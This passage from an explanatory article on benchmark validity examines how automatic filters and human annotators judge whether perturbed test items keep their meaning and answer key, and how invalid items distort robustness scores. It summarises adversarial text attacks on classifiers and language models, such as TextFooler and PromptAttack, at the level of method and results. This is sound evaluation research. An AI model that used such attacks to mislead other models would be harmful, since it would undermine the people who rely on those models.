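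The disagreement is about a filter's precision, the share of accepted edits that are valid, and its recall, the share of valid edits that it accepts. Morris and colleagues raised precision but lowered recall, so their success rates of 5% to 15% may understate BERT's real weaknesses. For a benchmark built from blind edits, low recall is usually a smaller problem than low precision, because the evaluator can generate more edits, whereas every invalid item the filter accepts has the wrong answer key or none. Low recall becomes a problem when the filter rejects some kinds of item more than others.

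### BERTScore and borrowed thresholds

BERTScore compares two texts word by word, using vectors that depend on each word's context. For every word in one text, it finds the most similar word in the other. Let *P* be the average of these best matches for the words of the original, and *R* the average for the words of the edited text. The score is then

BERTScore = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Unlike the Jaccard index, this gives credit for synonyms. But one wrong word has little effect on an average. If seven words of the museum sentence match perfectly and "open" matches "closed" at only 0.6, *P* and *R* are both 7.6/8, so the sentence with the opposite meaning scores 0.95. The same change in a longer text would score even higher.

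The reversal would have passed the filter in PromptAttack, a method in which a language model rewrites test items to mislead itself. *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) used BERTScore thresholds between 0.924 and 0.938, depending on the task. For edits to characters or words, the filter also allowed at most 15% of the words to change, and the reversal changes one in eight. If a rewrite failed the filter, PromptAttack used the original item instead.

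The researchers set the threshold for each task at the average BERTScore of the items in AdvGLUE, an earlier adversarial collection. This is circular, because it treats the similarity of earlier attacks to their originals as the standard for preserving meaning. AdvGLUE's items had been filtered for quality, but even if all of them were valid, many would score below the average, and an invalid item could score above it.

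Xu and colleagues support their filter with examples that score below 0.85 and have plainly changed in meaning. These examples justify rejecting low-scoring items, but they don't show that high-scoring items keep their meaning. In one of their examples of PromptAttack's output, "really bad movies" becomes "really sad movies". The review is probably still negative, but it now criticises a different kind of film. The stronger version of PromptAttack misled GPT-3.5 on 59% of items without the filter and 48% with it, and nobody knows how many of the remaining successes were valid.

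Other work suggests that the share may be low. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (2024) found that up to 87.9% of the examples produced by attacks with such constraints were invalid. Hauser and colleagues had earlier estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid for the four methods they studied. They counted an attack as valid only if people would rate every substitution in it above a set level, which was 5 for this estimate, and they treated the substitutions as independent. Their standard was preserved meaning, so some of the texts they counted as invalid will still have had the right label.

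Some researchers still use uncalibrated similarity thresholds. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues reworded the prompts that tell a language model how to grade answers. They report an average sentence similarity of 0.93 between versions and note that this exceeds "a commonly used high-similarity threshold of 0.80". But what 0.80 means depends on the encoder, the length of the texts and the scale. For example, TextFooler's official sentence threshold of 0.841 is on a scale based on angles and corresponds to a cosine of 0.878.

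In addition to applying that threshold, Subasic and colleagues had three language models rate the similarity of the prompts, which they put at 79% to 84%. People who judged whether two prompts asked for the same grading task gave an average of 76 out of 100. The encoder's similarity scores did not predict whether two prompts would lead to the same grades, which Subasic and colleagues take as a sign that the graders respond to surface wording. This is weak evidence, because nearly all the scores lay between 0.92 and 0.95, leaving little variation with which to predict grades. The encoder may also have missed differences in the instructions that mattered.

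### Entailment in both directions

A two-way entailment check, like the one in Faghih and colleagues' pipeline, passes a pair of texts only if each probably guarantees the other. A text that reverses the original's meaning should fail in both directions. "The museum is open on Mondays" should fail in only one, because a museum can be open to school groups and closed to other visitors. Similarity scores don't show which text has lost or gained a condition.

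The entailment model makes mistakes, and even a perfect one would check only what the texts assert. If an item asks how many words are in "The doctor is away", changing the sentence to "The doctor is not here" keeps the meaning but changes the answer from four to five.

A paraphrase can preserve content but lose words that assert nothing and still affect a model's accuracy. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had a language model paraphrase the partly finished reasoning of other models, which then continued from the new text. They compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to confirm that the content was the same. But the paraphrases had lost many expressions of doubt, such as "let me see". About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text. The models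 continued in the more confident style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit in the study, including the insertion of false statements. An entailment filter is unlikely to flag a missing "let me see", so an evaluator who wants to vary only the wording would need to count such expressions separately.

### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is more flexible than the other filters because its instructions can describe the task and specify which differences matter, but its error rate is unknown until someone measures it.

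Guard models decide whether a chatbot's response is safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied how often these models change their verdict when a response is paraphrased. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small open model, wrote the responses and the paraphrases and then judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning.

They tested the judge on STS-B, a benchmark of 1,379 sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5. If a score of 4 or more counts as equivalent, 338 of the pairs are equivalent. A judge's answer comes with a probability, so the researchers could also accept only its most confident decisions. The table gives their precision and recall, with the numbers of pairs worked out from them:

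| Pairs accepted | Number | Equivalent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every "yes" | 301 | 193 | 64.1% | 57.1% |
| "Yes" with a probability of at least 0.95 | 59 | 49 | 83.1% | 14.5% |
| "Yes" with a probability of at least 0.98 | 24 | 22 | 91.7% | 6.5% |

The paper's main text reports that the judge has over 90% precision on very similar pairs. Under this definition of equivalence, the judge reaches that precision only by rejecting more than nine in ten of the good paraphrases. The definition is also loose, because a score of 4 allows minor differences, and even a different date can change an answer.

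One of their published pairs turns "I cannot assist with that" into "Let's move on to another topic". The guard model Llama Guard 3 gave the first a safety score of 0.96 and the second 0.72. The edit changes the meaning, because the second sentence never states that the speaker can't help. It still preserves the label, because both sentences are safe refusals when they answer a harmful request. The pair is not clearly a mistake by the judge, because Pinneri and Louizos include almost the same sentence in a set of refusals that they checked by hand.

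Another pair, in which "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", is harder to defend. The safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but the first sentence excludes everyone while the second excludes only people without permission, so a guard could have good reason to score them differently. The researchers count a response as unstable if even one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so one bad paraphrase can produce a failure. They also train guards to give all the paraphrases of a response similar scores, and a guard trained on a pair like this one learns to ignore a real difference.

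### Why a judge needs near misses from the same task

A judge's precision on one collection of pairs may not carry over to another, because precision depends on the share of pairs that are equivalent. On STS-B, the judge wrongly accepted 108 of the 1,041 pairs that were not equivalent, or about 10%, and its precision was 64%. Suppose an evaluator uses it on 1,000 paraphrases, 900 of them valid. If its error rates stay the same, it accepts about 514 of the valid paraphrases and 10 of the invalid ones, for a precision of 98%.

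But the judge's error rates probably won't stay the same. The non-equivalent pairs in STS-B include unrelated sentences, which any judge can reject, whereas a paraphrase model's failures are usually near misses, such as a lost "not" or a dropped condition. If the judge accepts half of the 100 faulty paraphrases, precision falls to 91%, barely above the 90% without a filter, and the evaluator also loses 386 good paraphrases.

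A useful test of an automatic check uses pairs of original and perturbed items from the benchmark itself, some valid and some with one small change that alters the answer. For questions about opening hours, that change might swap "open" and "closed", name a different day or restrict entry to members. For arithmetic, it might alter a number or turn "half of them" into "half of the rest". People have to confirm which pairs are valid. The evaluator should report precision and recall for each type of change, since a check that catches every altered number may still miss a dropped condition. It also helps to choose the threshold on some of the pairs and measure error rates on the rest, because a threshold tuned to particular pairs will look better on those pairs than on new ones.

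When an adversarial search produces the edits, filters should also be tested on the texts it produces. Chiang and Lee recommend testing filters on such abnormal sentences, which may differ greatly from the text the filters were built for. Error rates measured on blind edits can't replace this test, because a search tends to collect the invalid edits that a filter misses.

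## Checking perturbed items with people

Measuring a filter's error rates requires people to judge which edits are valid. But the share they judge valid depends heavily on what the evaluator asks them.

TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in an IMDb review that complained about "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. Mozes and colleagues, in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had people rate the sentiment of the whole edited review from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 1.0, the most negative score possible, so the edit preserved the label. But hardly anyone would say "neatest" means the same as "dullest", so a study that had people judge whether the meaning stayed the same would have counted this edit as a failure.

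### What annotators can do

Annotators can solve the edited item without seeing the original or the answer key, and the evaluator then compares their answers with the key. This is the most direct test of whether an edit preserved the label.

Raters can also see both versions and rate how similar they are. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. For example, "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The museum is closed on Mondays" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Hauser and colleagues add that people won't pay attention to the details when comparing two long documents, so their raters saw only the words around each change, with the new word highlighted.

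Annotators can also judge whether the edit kept the meaning or whether it kept the answer, which are separate questions. In *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022), 60 volunteers judged meaning in one task and sentiment in another, with the edited words marked.

The question people are asked can change which program looks best. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, people compared edited reviews with the originals, then judged the sentiment of the edited reviews without the originals. They rated TextFooler's edits the most similar, but another program kept the sentiment more often. Choosing a program by its similarity ratings would therefore have produced more wrong labels.

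The amount of context that raters see also affects their scores. Hauser and colleagues had people rate some word pairs in isolation and others inside a short stretch of text. Pairs from PWWS, which pools the synonyms of every sense of a word, averaged 3.83 out of 7 in isolation and 2.70 in context. Pairs from TextFooler fell only from 3.88 to 3.47. Raters who see only the word pairs therefore miss many of the errors that come from picking the wrong sense.

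### TextFooler's validity rate in six studies

Researchers have checked TextFooler's output often enough to compare the results. Besides the studies already mentioned, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. *AdvExpander* (2020) presents a different attack and uses TextFooler for comparison.

| Study | Texts | What people did | Result for TextFooler |
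|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 100 short film reviews | Rated each pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) | 0.91 |
| Jin and colleagues | The same reviews | Labelled the originals and the edits | 92% got the same label |
| Morris and colleagues | Film and Yelp reviews | Rated from 1 to 5 whether the edit kept the meaning | 3.28 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words | Labelled the edits | 85.9% matched the key |
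| Dyrmishi and colleagues | The same kinds of review | Rated from 1 to 4 whether the edit kept the meaning | 2.47 |
| Mozes and colleagues | Full-length IMDb reviews | Rated the sentiment of the edits | 93% matched the key |
| *AdvExpander* | Pairs of questions | Judged whether the two questions ask the same thing | 71.5% matched the key |
| Hauser and colleagues | AG News stories and Yelp reviews | Rated single substitutions from 1 to 7 | An estimated 4% of attacks have only acceptable substitutions |

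In these studies, people who labelled the sentiment of TextFooler's reviews usually agreed with the original label. People who judged whether the reviews kept their meaning gave much less favourable ratings, averaging 3.28 in Morris and colleagues' study, which is close to "Not sure" on their scale. Both results can be true because a negative review can lose much of its original meaning and still be negative.

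Jin and colleagues' similarity score of 0.91 looks out of place, since similarity is closer to meaning than to sentiment. Their question may have been too lenient, as Morris and colleagues suspect. But only two people judged each text, and the attack targeted an older kind of network, which took slightly fewer edits to fool than BERT. The score is also hard to interpret, because out of 100 pairs it could mean 91 similar and 9 dissimilar, or 82 similar and 18 ambiguous.

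A validity rate measured on sentiment items doesn't apply to other tasks. In one pair of questions, TextFooler changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". A review that mentions an engineer would keep its label after this change, but such a detail can affect whether two questions have the same meaning. Jin and colleagues also found less agreement on entailment items (85%) than on film reviews.

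Even for sentiment, the results vary. Xu and colleagues concluded that all the attacks they tested partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. For BAE, an attack that takes substitute words from BERT, Mozes and colleagues found that 82% of successful edits preserved the sentiment, while only 55.4% of the labels in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey matched the answer key. The length of the texts probably explains some of this gap. IMDb reviews average over 200 words, and reviewers tend to state their opinion more than once, so one reversed word rarely changes the overall sentiment.

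The rate also depends on how a study treats neutral answers. Asthana and colleagues had five people rate each of 5,581 edited texts from 1 to 5. If the median rating for a positive or negative text was exactly 3, they counted its label as lost. Mozes and colleagues excluded texts with an average rating of exactly 3, and Dyrmishi and colleagues offered only "positive" and "negative" as answers.

Suppose a program perturbs 100 positive reviews, and readers judge 60 still positive, 15 negative and 25 neutral. Counting the neutral reviews as failures gives a validity rate of 60%. Excluding them gives 60 out of 75, or 80%. If readers have to choose and split evenly on the neutral ones, the rate is about 72%. Differences in how neutral reviews are counted may partly explain why Asthana and colleagues found that only about half of their sentiment items kept their label.

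### Why unedited items need checking too

Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey covered nine attacks that replace words, with over 3,000 texts from three collections of reviews. Each participant went through three stages:

1. They read five edited and five unedited texts in random order, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. They labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it.
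2. They read four more edited texts, were told how many words had changed in each, and tried to pick them out.
3. They saw the same four texts beside the originals and judged whether the edit had kept the meaning or added grammatical errors.

The order matters, because a reader who has seen the original can no longer judge the edited text on its own.

| | Edited texts | Unedited texts |
|---|---|---|
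| Label matched the key | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| Readers suspected a computer had altered the text | 60.33% | 21.43% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

People disagreed with the key on 28% of the edited texts and 11% of the unedited texts. The disagreements on unedited texts came from slips, unclear reviews and perhaps wrong keys, so the edits account for the difference of about 17 percentage points. Checking only the edited texts would have overstated the effect of the edits.

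The baseline also makes it possible to estimate the share of valid edits, *v*. Suppose that people label a clear text correctly 88.78% of the time, whether or not a program has edited it, and that every invalid edit reverses the sentiment. People then give the original label to 11.22% of the reversed texts by mistake, so

0.8878*v* + 0.1122(1 − *v*) = 0.7186,

which gives *v* ≈ 0.78. If invalid edits instead make the text so unclear that people guess, 0.5 replaces 0.1122 and *v* falls to 0.56. The survey can't tell these cases apart because it had no option for an unclear text. The uncertainty is greatest for the worst attacks. BAE's 55.4% is compatible with 57% valid edits if the rest are reversals, but with only 14% if the rest are unreadable.

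For TextFooler, the same calculation gives 93% to 96%. The match rates for TextFooler (85.9%) and three other attacks were not significantly different from the rate for unedited texts. But TextFooler's match rate comes from 192 judgements, so its margin of error is about five points, and a small share of invalid edits could have gone unnoticed.

The baseline also affects how to interpret the naturalness result. The questionnaire began by explaining that a computer had altered some texts, which probably made people suspicious of all of them. They suspected about 20% of the unedited texts, so the 60% for edited texts includes suspicion that the edits didn't cause.

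People found texts with more changed words more suspicious and less clear, but the number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether they chose the original label. The researchers balanced the sample across edit sizes, up to 40% of the words, so their overall rates may differ from the rates for each attack's usual output.

One result in the survey looks like a mistake in processing the answers. Participants were reported to have found more grammatical errors in texts they took for human writing than in texts they thought a computer had altered. But the question was whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so this result would be expected if "yes" answers were counted as errors. The same mistake would explain why CLARE, another attack, had the most errors when people read the edited texts alone and the fewest when they also saw the originals. The published figures don't show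 whether this happened, but evaluators can avoid the risk by wording every question so that "yes" means the text is fine.

### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues' 4% is an estimate, because they had people rate single substitutions instead of whole texts. They call an attack valid if every substitution in it is acceptable. Let *q* be the share of acceptable substitutions and *p*(*i*) the share of successful attacks that change exactly *i* words. If substitutions are independent, the share of valid attacks is

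Σ *p*(*i*) *q*ⁱ.

For TextFooler, 24% of substitutions in context scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "Somewhat Agree" that the edit preserves the meaning. If each substitution independently has a probability *q* = 0.24 of being valid, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two has a 5.8% chance (0.24²), and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Suppose 10% of attacks change one word, 20% change two, 30% change three and 40% change four. Then 4.1% of all attacks would be valid, and more than half of those would change only one word.

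The estimate is sensitive to *q*, which comes from 100 substitutions and has a margin of error of about eight points. If an attack replaces two words, the chance that it is valid could be from about 2% to 10%.

It is also doubtful that substitutions are acceptable independently of one another. Hauser and colleagues think this assumption makes their estimate too high, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each would pass alone. But acceptable substitutions may cluster in certain texts, such as those with many common words that have close synonyms. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would have only acceptable substitutions and the rest would have none, so 24% of attacks would be valid regardless of how many words they replaced.

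The 4% is also about preserved meaning, so it is a poor guide to how many labels are wrong.

### When people write the edits

Evaluators can have people write the edits to try to avoid invalid items. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDb reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers saw which words mattered most to the classifier and how each replacement affected its output. Other people then rated the edited reviews.

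Only 58% of the successful human edits kept the review's original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. The 58% figure is imprecise because it comes from about 80 reviews, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The workers' edits that did not fool the classifier kept the original sentiment much more often, in 90% of cases. The instructions were the same for both groups of edits, so the difference probably comes from selection, because reversing a review's sentiment is an easy way to change a good classifier's answer. BAE showed the same pattern, with 82% of successful edits and 97% of unsuccessful ones keeping the original sentiment. People who write edits using a classifier's feedback are conducting an adversarial search, so someone else needs to check their edits.

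### What AdvGLUE's 90% rejection rate means

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built one of the most carefully checked collections of edited text. The collection, AdvGLUE, covers five tasks from GLUE, a set of language benchmarks. They processed the automatic word-level edits as follows:

1. Programs searched for edits that fooled one of three classifiers.
2. An edit survived only if it also fooled the other two and changed no more than 15% of the words.
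3. Crowdworkers trained on 20 unedited items and saw the correct answer after each. Those who got at least 85% right qualified for the main task.
4. Five qualified workers labelled each edited item. It entered the collection only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original key.

*Adversarial GLUE* rejected about 90% of its edits, most of them before a person saw them. Its abstract says that around 90% either change the meaning or mislead human annotators, which readers could mistake for the share that people found invalid. An appendix gives the reasons for rejection, shown here for film reviews. TextBugger is an attack that mostly adds typos.

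| What happened to the edits | TextFooler (%) | TextBugger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool the other classifiers | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Changed too many words | 11.1 | 22.4 |
| Fewer than four workers agreed | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Entered the collection | 9.4 | 10.0 |

TextFooler and TextBugger have almost the same overall rejection rate, but people accepted 37% of the TextFooler edits they saw and 78% of the TextBugger edits. An edit that fails to fool a second classifier may still be valid, so the 90% figure is a poor measure of validity.

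The 37% isn't a general validity rate for TextFooler either. Requiring an edit to fool three classifiers favours edits that change the correct label, as any adversarial search does. The cap on changed words probably favours edits that preserve it. The human check would also reject some unedited items. On 100 unedited items from MNLI, an entailment benchmark, the majority answer of qualified workers differed from the key 15% of the time.

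An item can pass the check and still read unnaturally. One AdvGLUE question asks which people you've never met have "infected your life the most", where the original had "influenced". Enough workers still judged that it meant the same as the question it was paired with for it to pass.

Wang and colleagues did not apply the check to edits that add distracting text, such as a random web link, or to items from hand-written collections, because they considered these valid by construction or because of earlier annotation. These items make up about 35% of the 4,978 in the test set.

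### Measuring agreement

Annotators who guess will sometimes agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when several people label each item:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the average share of pairs of annotators who agree on an item and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often annotators use each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Wang and colleagues describe values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate and from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial.

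If four out of five people choose one label and the fifth chooses another, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so the observed agreement *P* is 0.6. With two equally common labels, the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, is 0.5. A set in which every item has one dissenter therefore has a kappa of only 0.2.

This was also the kappa for TextFooler's edited film reviews before Wang and colleagues removed the items that failed the human check. Kappa was 0.50 for TextBugger's reviews and 0.74 for unedited ones, so TextFooler's edits made the sentiment much less clear to readers. After the removal, TextFooler's kappa rose to 0.49. Some of that rise was inevitable because the procedure discarded every item with two or more dissenters, so the kappa from before the removal better measures how clear an attack's output is.

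Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same, as they should be when a good program made the edits. Suppose two annotators each judge 95% of the edits valid and agree on 94% of them. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. An evaluator should report the plain agreement rate alongside kappa. Neither figure measures the share of edits that are valid, as the agreement figures for recent sets of paraphrases showed.

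### A protocol for checking items

An evaluator who plans to reuse the original answer key could check the edited items like this:

1. **Have people solve the items blind.** Annotators answer each edited item without seeing the original, the key or a model's answer. Nobody gets two versions of the same item.
2. **Mix in unedited originals.** Annotators don't know which items are edited. If their answers match the key on 94% of the originals and 88% of the edited items, the edits account for about six points. The two groups should contain the same mix of tasks and labels, which is easiest to arrange if different people see the two versions of each item.
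3. **Choose annotators who can solve the originals.** A short test on unedited items, like the one for AdvGLUE, is enough for film reviews. Medical or legal items need people from the field, because a crowdworker who can't answer the original can't tell whether an edit has damaged it.
4. **Offer "unanswerable" and "more than one correct answer".** Without these options, people have to guess on broken items, and some guesses will match the key. The evaluator should report these answers separately instead of excluding them.
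5. **Get several independent answers per item.** Three people can produce a majority, and five give a better idea of how unclear an item is. The report should include plain agreement and kappa for both the originals and the edited items.
6. **Examine the mismatches.** A further annotator sees both versions and the key, then decides whether the cause was a slip, a key that was already wrong, an invalid edit or an edit that only made the item harder.
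7. **Ask about meaning separately.** This is necessary only if the evaluator claims that the edits preserve meaning. Annotators should see the changed words highlighted in context and judge whether the change keeps the meaning, after they have finished the blind task.
8. **Publish the number of items rejected at each step.** Readers can then distinguish the items that people found invalid from those that an automatic rule removed.

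## How invalid items distort a score

Once people have estimated the share *v* of perturbed items that are invalid, an evaluator can work out roughly how much of a drop in accuracy those items could explain. The calculation also needs the model's original accuracy *A* and its accuracy *c* on the invalid items when scored against the original answer key.

Assume that the invalid variants come from items of average difficulty and that the edits have no other effect on the model. It still scores *A* on the valid variants, so its new accuracy is (1 − *v*)*A* + *vc*, and the loss is

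*A* − [(1 − *v*)*A* + *vc*] = *v*(*A* − *c*).

If a test has four options per question and 10% of the variants are so garbled that models guess, *c* is 25%. A model that started at 90% loses 6.5 points, while one that started at 50% loses 2.5 because it had fewer correct answers to lose. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the models shrinks from 40 points to 36.

*c* depends on how the edit damaged the item. If the edit makes another option correct, a perfect model scores zero on that item against the old key. If the model has memorized the original question, or can infer it from the garbled version, *c* may be far above 25%.

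### Synonym substitution on MMLU

The MMLU results of Kostić and colleagues fit the pattern the formula predicts. Scores dropped by 7.72 points on average, but larger models tended to lose more (the correlation with size was 0.84). Based on rounded scores, only two of the 253 pairs of models swapped places. Kostić and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that larger models are less robust on this benchmark. But larger models also tend to start with higher scores, so invalid items would lower their scores more even if every model were equally robust.

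Rearranging the formula gives *v* = loss / (*A* − *c*), the share of invalid items that would explain a model's whole loss. The table uses *c* = 25% and also shows each model's predicted loss at *v* = 18%.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share *v* that explains the loss (%) | Predicted loss if *v* = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.0 |
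| Gemma-3-27b | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 57.2 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-3-1b | 38.8 | 2.7 | 19.6 | 2.5 |

Of the 23 models, 21 scored clearly above chance. For 16 of them, the estimated *v* is between about 16% and 21%, and the full range is 15% to 24%. These shares are calculated from the published scores, and nobody has confirmed them by reading the items.

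The required shares also depend on *c*. Suppose every invalid edit makes a different option correct, and models answer the new questions as accurately as the old ones, with their mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. Then *c* is (1 − *A*)/3, and the required shares fall by a quarter, to roughly 12–16% for the same 16 models.

The formula fits only loosely. The strongest models lost less than it predicts for an 18% share, and some mid-ranked models lost more. Strong models may be better at working out what a damaged question meant, or weaker models may really be more sensitive to wording.

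Real brittleness could produce the same pattern. If every item were valid but the unfamiliar words left each model guessing on 18% of the questions, the losses would be identical, because the formula is the same whatever the reason for guessing. Valid but harder wording, such as "Ladder of necessities", would also lower scores. A mixture of causes seems more likely than invalid items alone, since 16% to 21% would be a high failure rate for a language model told to preserve the meaning.

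The results on the SQuAD reading test are harder to explain by invalid items. Gemini-2.5-flash fell 2.5 points from 94.3, and Gemma-3-270m fell 2.6 points from 36.0. If the same invalid items had caused both losses, and neither model scored anything on them, Gemma should have lost only about one point. At least some of its loss probably has another cause.

Invalid items also complicate comparisons between kinds of edit. Kostić and colleagues found that changing the sentence structure lowered MMLU accuracy by only 1.64 points, and concluded that models are more sensitive to words than to grammar. But replacing words may also invalidate more items than turning an active sentence into a passive one.

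Kostić and colleagues have released their perturbed datasets, so others could audit the items to estimate how much of a drop in score comes from invalid ones. If 2% of the MMLU items were invalid, they could explain at most 1.7 of the 9.7 points that GPT-OSS-120b lost. If 16% were invalid, they would explain nearly all of the loss.

### Paraphrased arithmetic and a second judge

In GSM8K, a model must produce a number instead of choosing an option. If a paraphrase changes the answer, a model that solves the new problem will almost never match the old key, so *c* is close to zero unless the model has memorised the original.

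In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models. Each model's average accuracy across wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than its accuracy on the original wording. That average covers about nine wordings, including the original, so accuracy on the paraphrases alone was slightly lower still. With *c* = 0, an invalid share of about 5% to 9%, depending on the model, would explain the whole loss.

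Annotators disagreed with the paraphrase filter on 7.6% of GSM8K pairs, which is within that range. This disagreement rate doesn't measure how many paraphrases are valid, but it is too high to rule out invalid paraphrases as the main cause of the drop.

Faghih and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 had approved as well. They report a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the model's result for the original wording differs from its majority result across all the wordings:

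| Model | Mismatch rate with one judge (%) | With GPT-5 as a second judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66 | 1.35 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12 | 2.91 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68 | 13.10 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70 | 18.78 |

The second judge removed about a third of GPT-4.1's mismatches and half of GPT-4.1-mini's, but hardly any of Llama-3 8B's. This may be because a few bad paraphrases affect every model. They would then account for a large share of the mismatches of a strong model, which has few real failures, but only a very small share of a weak model's. Qwen-3 32B's mismatches also fell, which suggests that the second judge was not just favouring other OpenAI models.

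The evidence for this is weak, because a change of 1.1 points is only about 11 questions. When the much stricter GPT-5.4-mini was the second judge, GPT-4.1's rate fell only to 2.67%, possibly because the majority result became less stable with so few paraphrases left.

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the filter is. This is convincing for Llama-3 8B but less so for GPT-4.1, whose measured instability may have come partly from invalid items.

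### When every variant has to be right

Invalid variants do the most damage to metrics that require a model to answer every variant of a question correctly. If each of *k* variants independently has a chance *v* of being invalid, the share of sets with no invalid variant is (1 − *v*)ᵏ:

| Invalid share *v* | 3 variants | 5 variants | 8 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 3% | 91% | 86% | 78% |
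| 5% | 86% | 77% | 66% |

If 3% of variants are invalid and each question has eight variants, only 78% of sets contain no invalid variants. A model that solved every item would score 97% on average accuracy but 78% on a metric that requires every variant in a set to be marked correct, assuming it never matched the original answer key on an invalid item.

Invalid variants may not be independent, since a long or ambiguous question is more likely to produce several. The share of damaged sets could range from 3%, if the invalid variants filled whole sets, to 24%, if no two fell in the same set.

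Faghih and colleagues compare this strict accuracy with the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording. They call the difference a "reliability gap" between what a model can do and what it does consistently. Invalid variants hardly affect the lenient figure, because one correct answer is enough. The perfect model would therefore have a reliability gap of 22 points, caused entirely by the invalid items.

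In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih and colleagues checked whether the inconsistency was just random variation between runs. They gave models five attempts at each question, using either five different wordings or the same wording five times. The share of questions answered correctly all five times was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower with different wordings.

This comparison makes random variation an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out invalid wordings. If 1% of wordings were invalid, a perfect model would get all five attempts right on 99% of questions with one repeated wording and on 95% with five different ones. The invalid wordings would create a four-point difference even though the model was insensitive to wording.

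### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses an especially strict version of this metric. It tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, some with images. The questions form 136 families of four, each built from one original question, called a seed. The other three change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total.

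The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt but passed only 85.8% of families on average. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would pass 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The errors therefore cluster in certain questions. Either a real weakness in the models or a wrong answer key would cause this, so an auditor should start with the questions that strong models fail repeatedly.

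Kelly and colleagues had reason to check the seeds carefully, because selecting questions that models get wrong favours faulty items, as adversarial search does. At least one of five models had to get each seed wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain and that people could solve it without expertise. Faisal adds that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, but describes no such test for the variants.

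The variants need their own check, because moving or replacing an object can change the correct answer and require a new key. Adding a half-hidden mug to a picture may leave it with no clear count, even if the original had one. With 408 variants, an error rate of 1% would mean about four invalid variants, which could make every model fail up to four families, or 3% of all families.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, passed 92.4% of families, so at most about ten families can contain a question that a competent model is bound to fail, unless Astra happened to match a wrong answer key. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%, so bad items can't explain most of the lower-scoring models' failures.

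Human scores on whole families would help in judging the top models. The raters averaged 90.8% on the seeds in a single attempt. If they did as well on the variants and their errors were independent, they would get all four questions in a family right 68% of the time. People would presumably do better if they checked their work, but the seed scores alone don't show that they would pass nearly every family.

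### How many items to audit

If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen variants and finds no invalid ones, the invalid share could still be about 3%. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. In general, when an auditor finds no faults in *n* items, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. The limit rises if the auditor finds any faults:

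| Items audited | Highest plausible share with no faults found | With one fault | With two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

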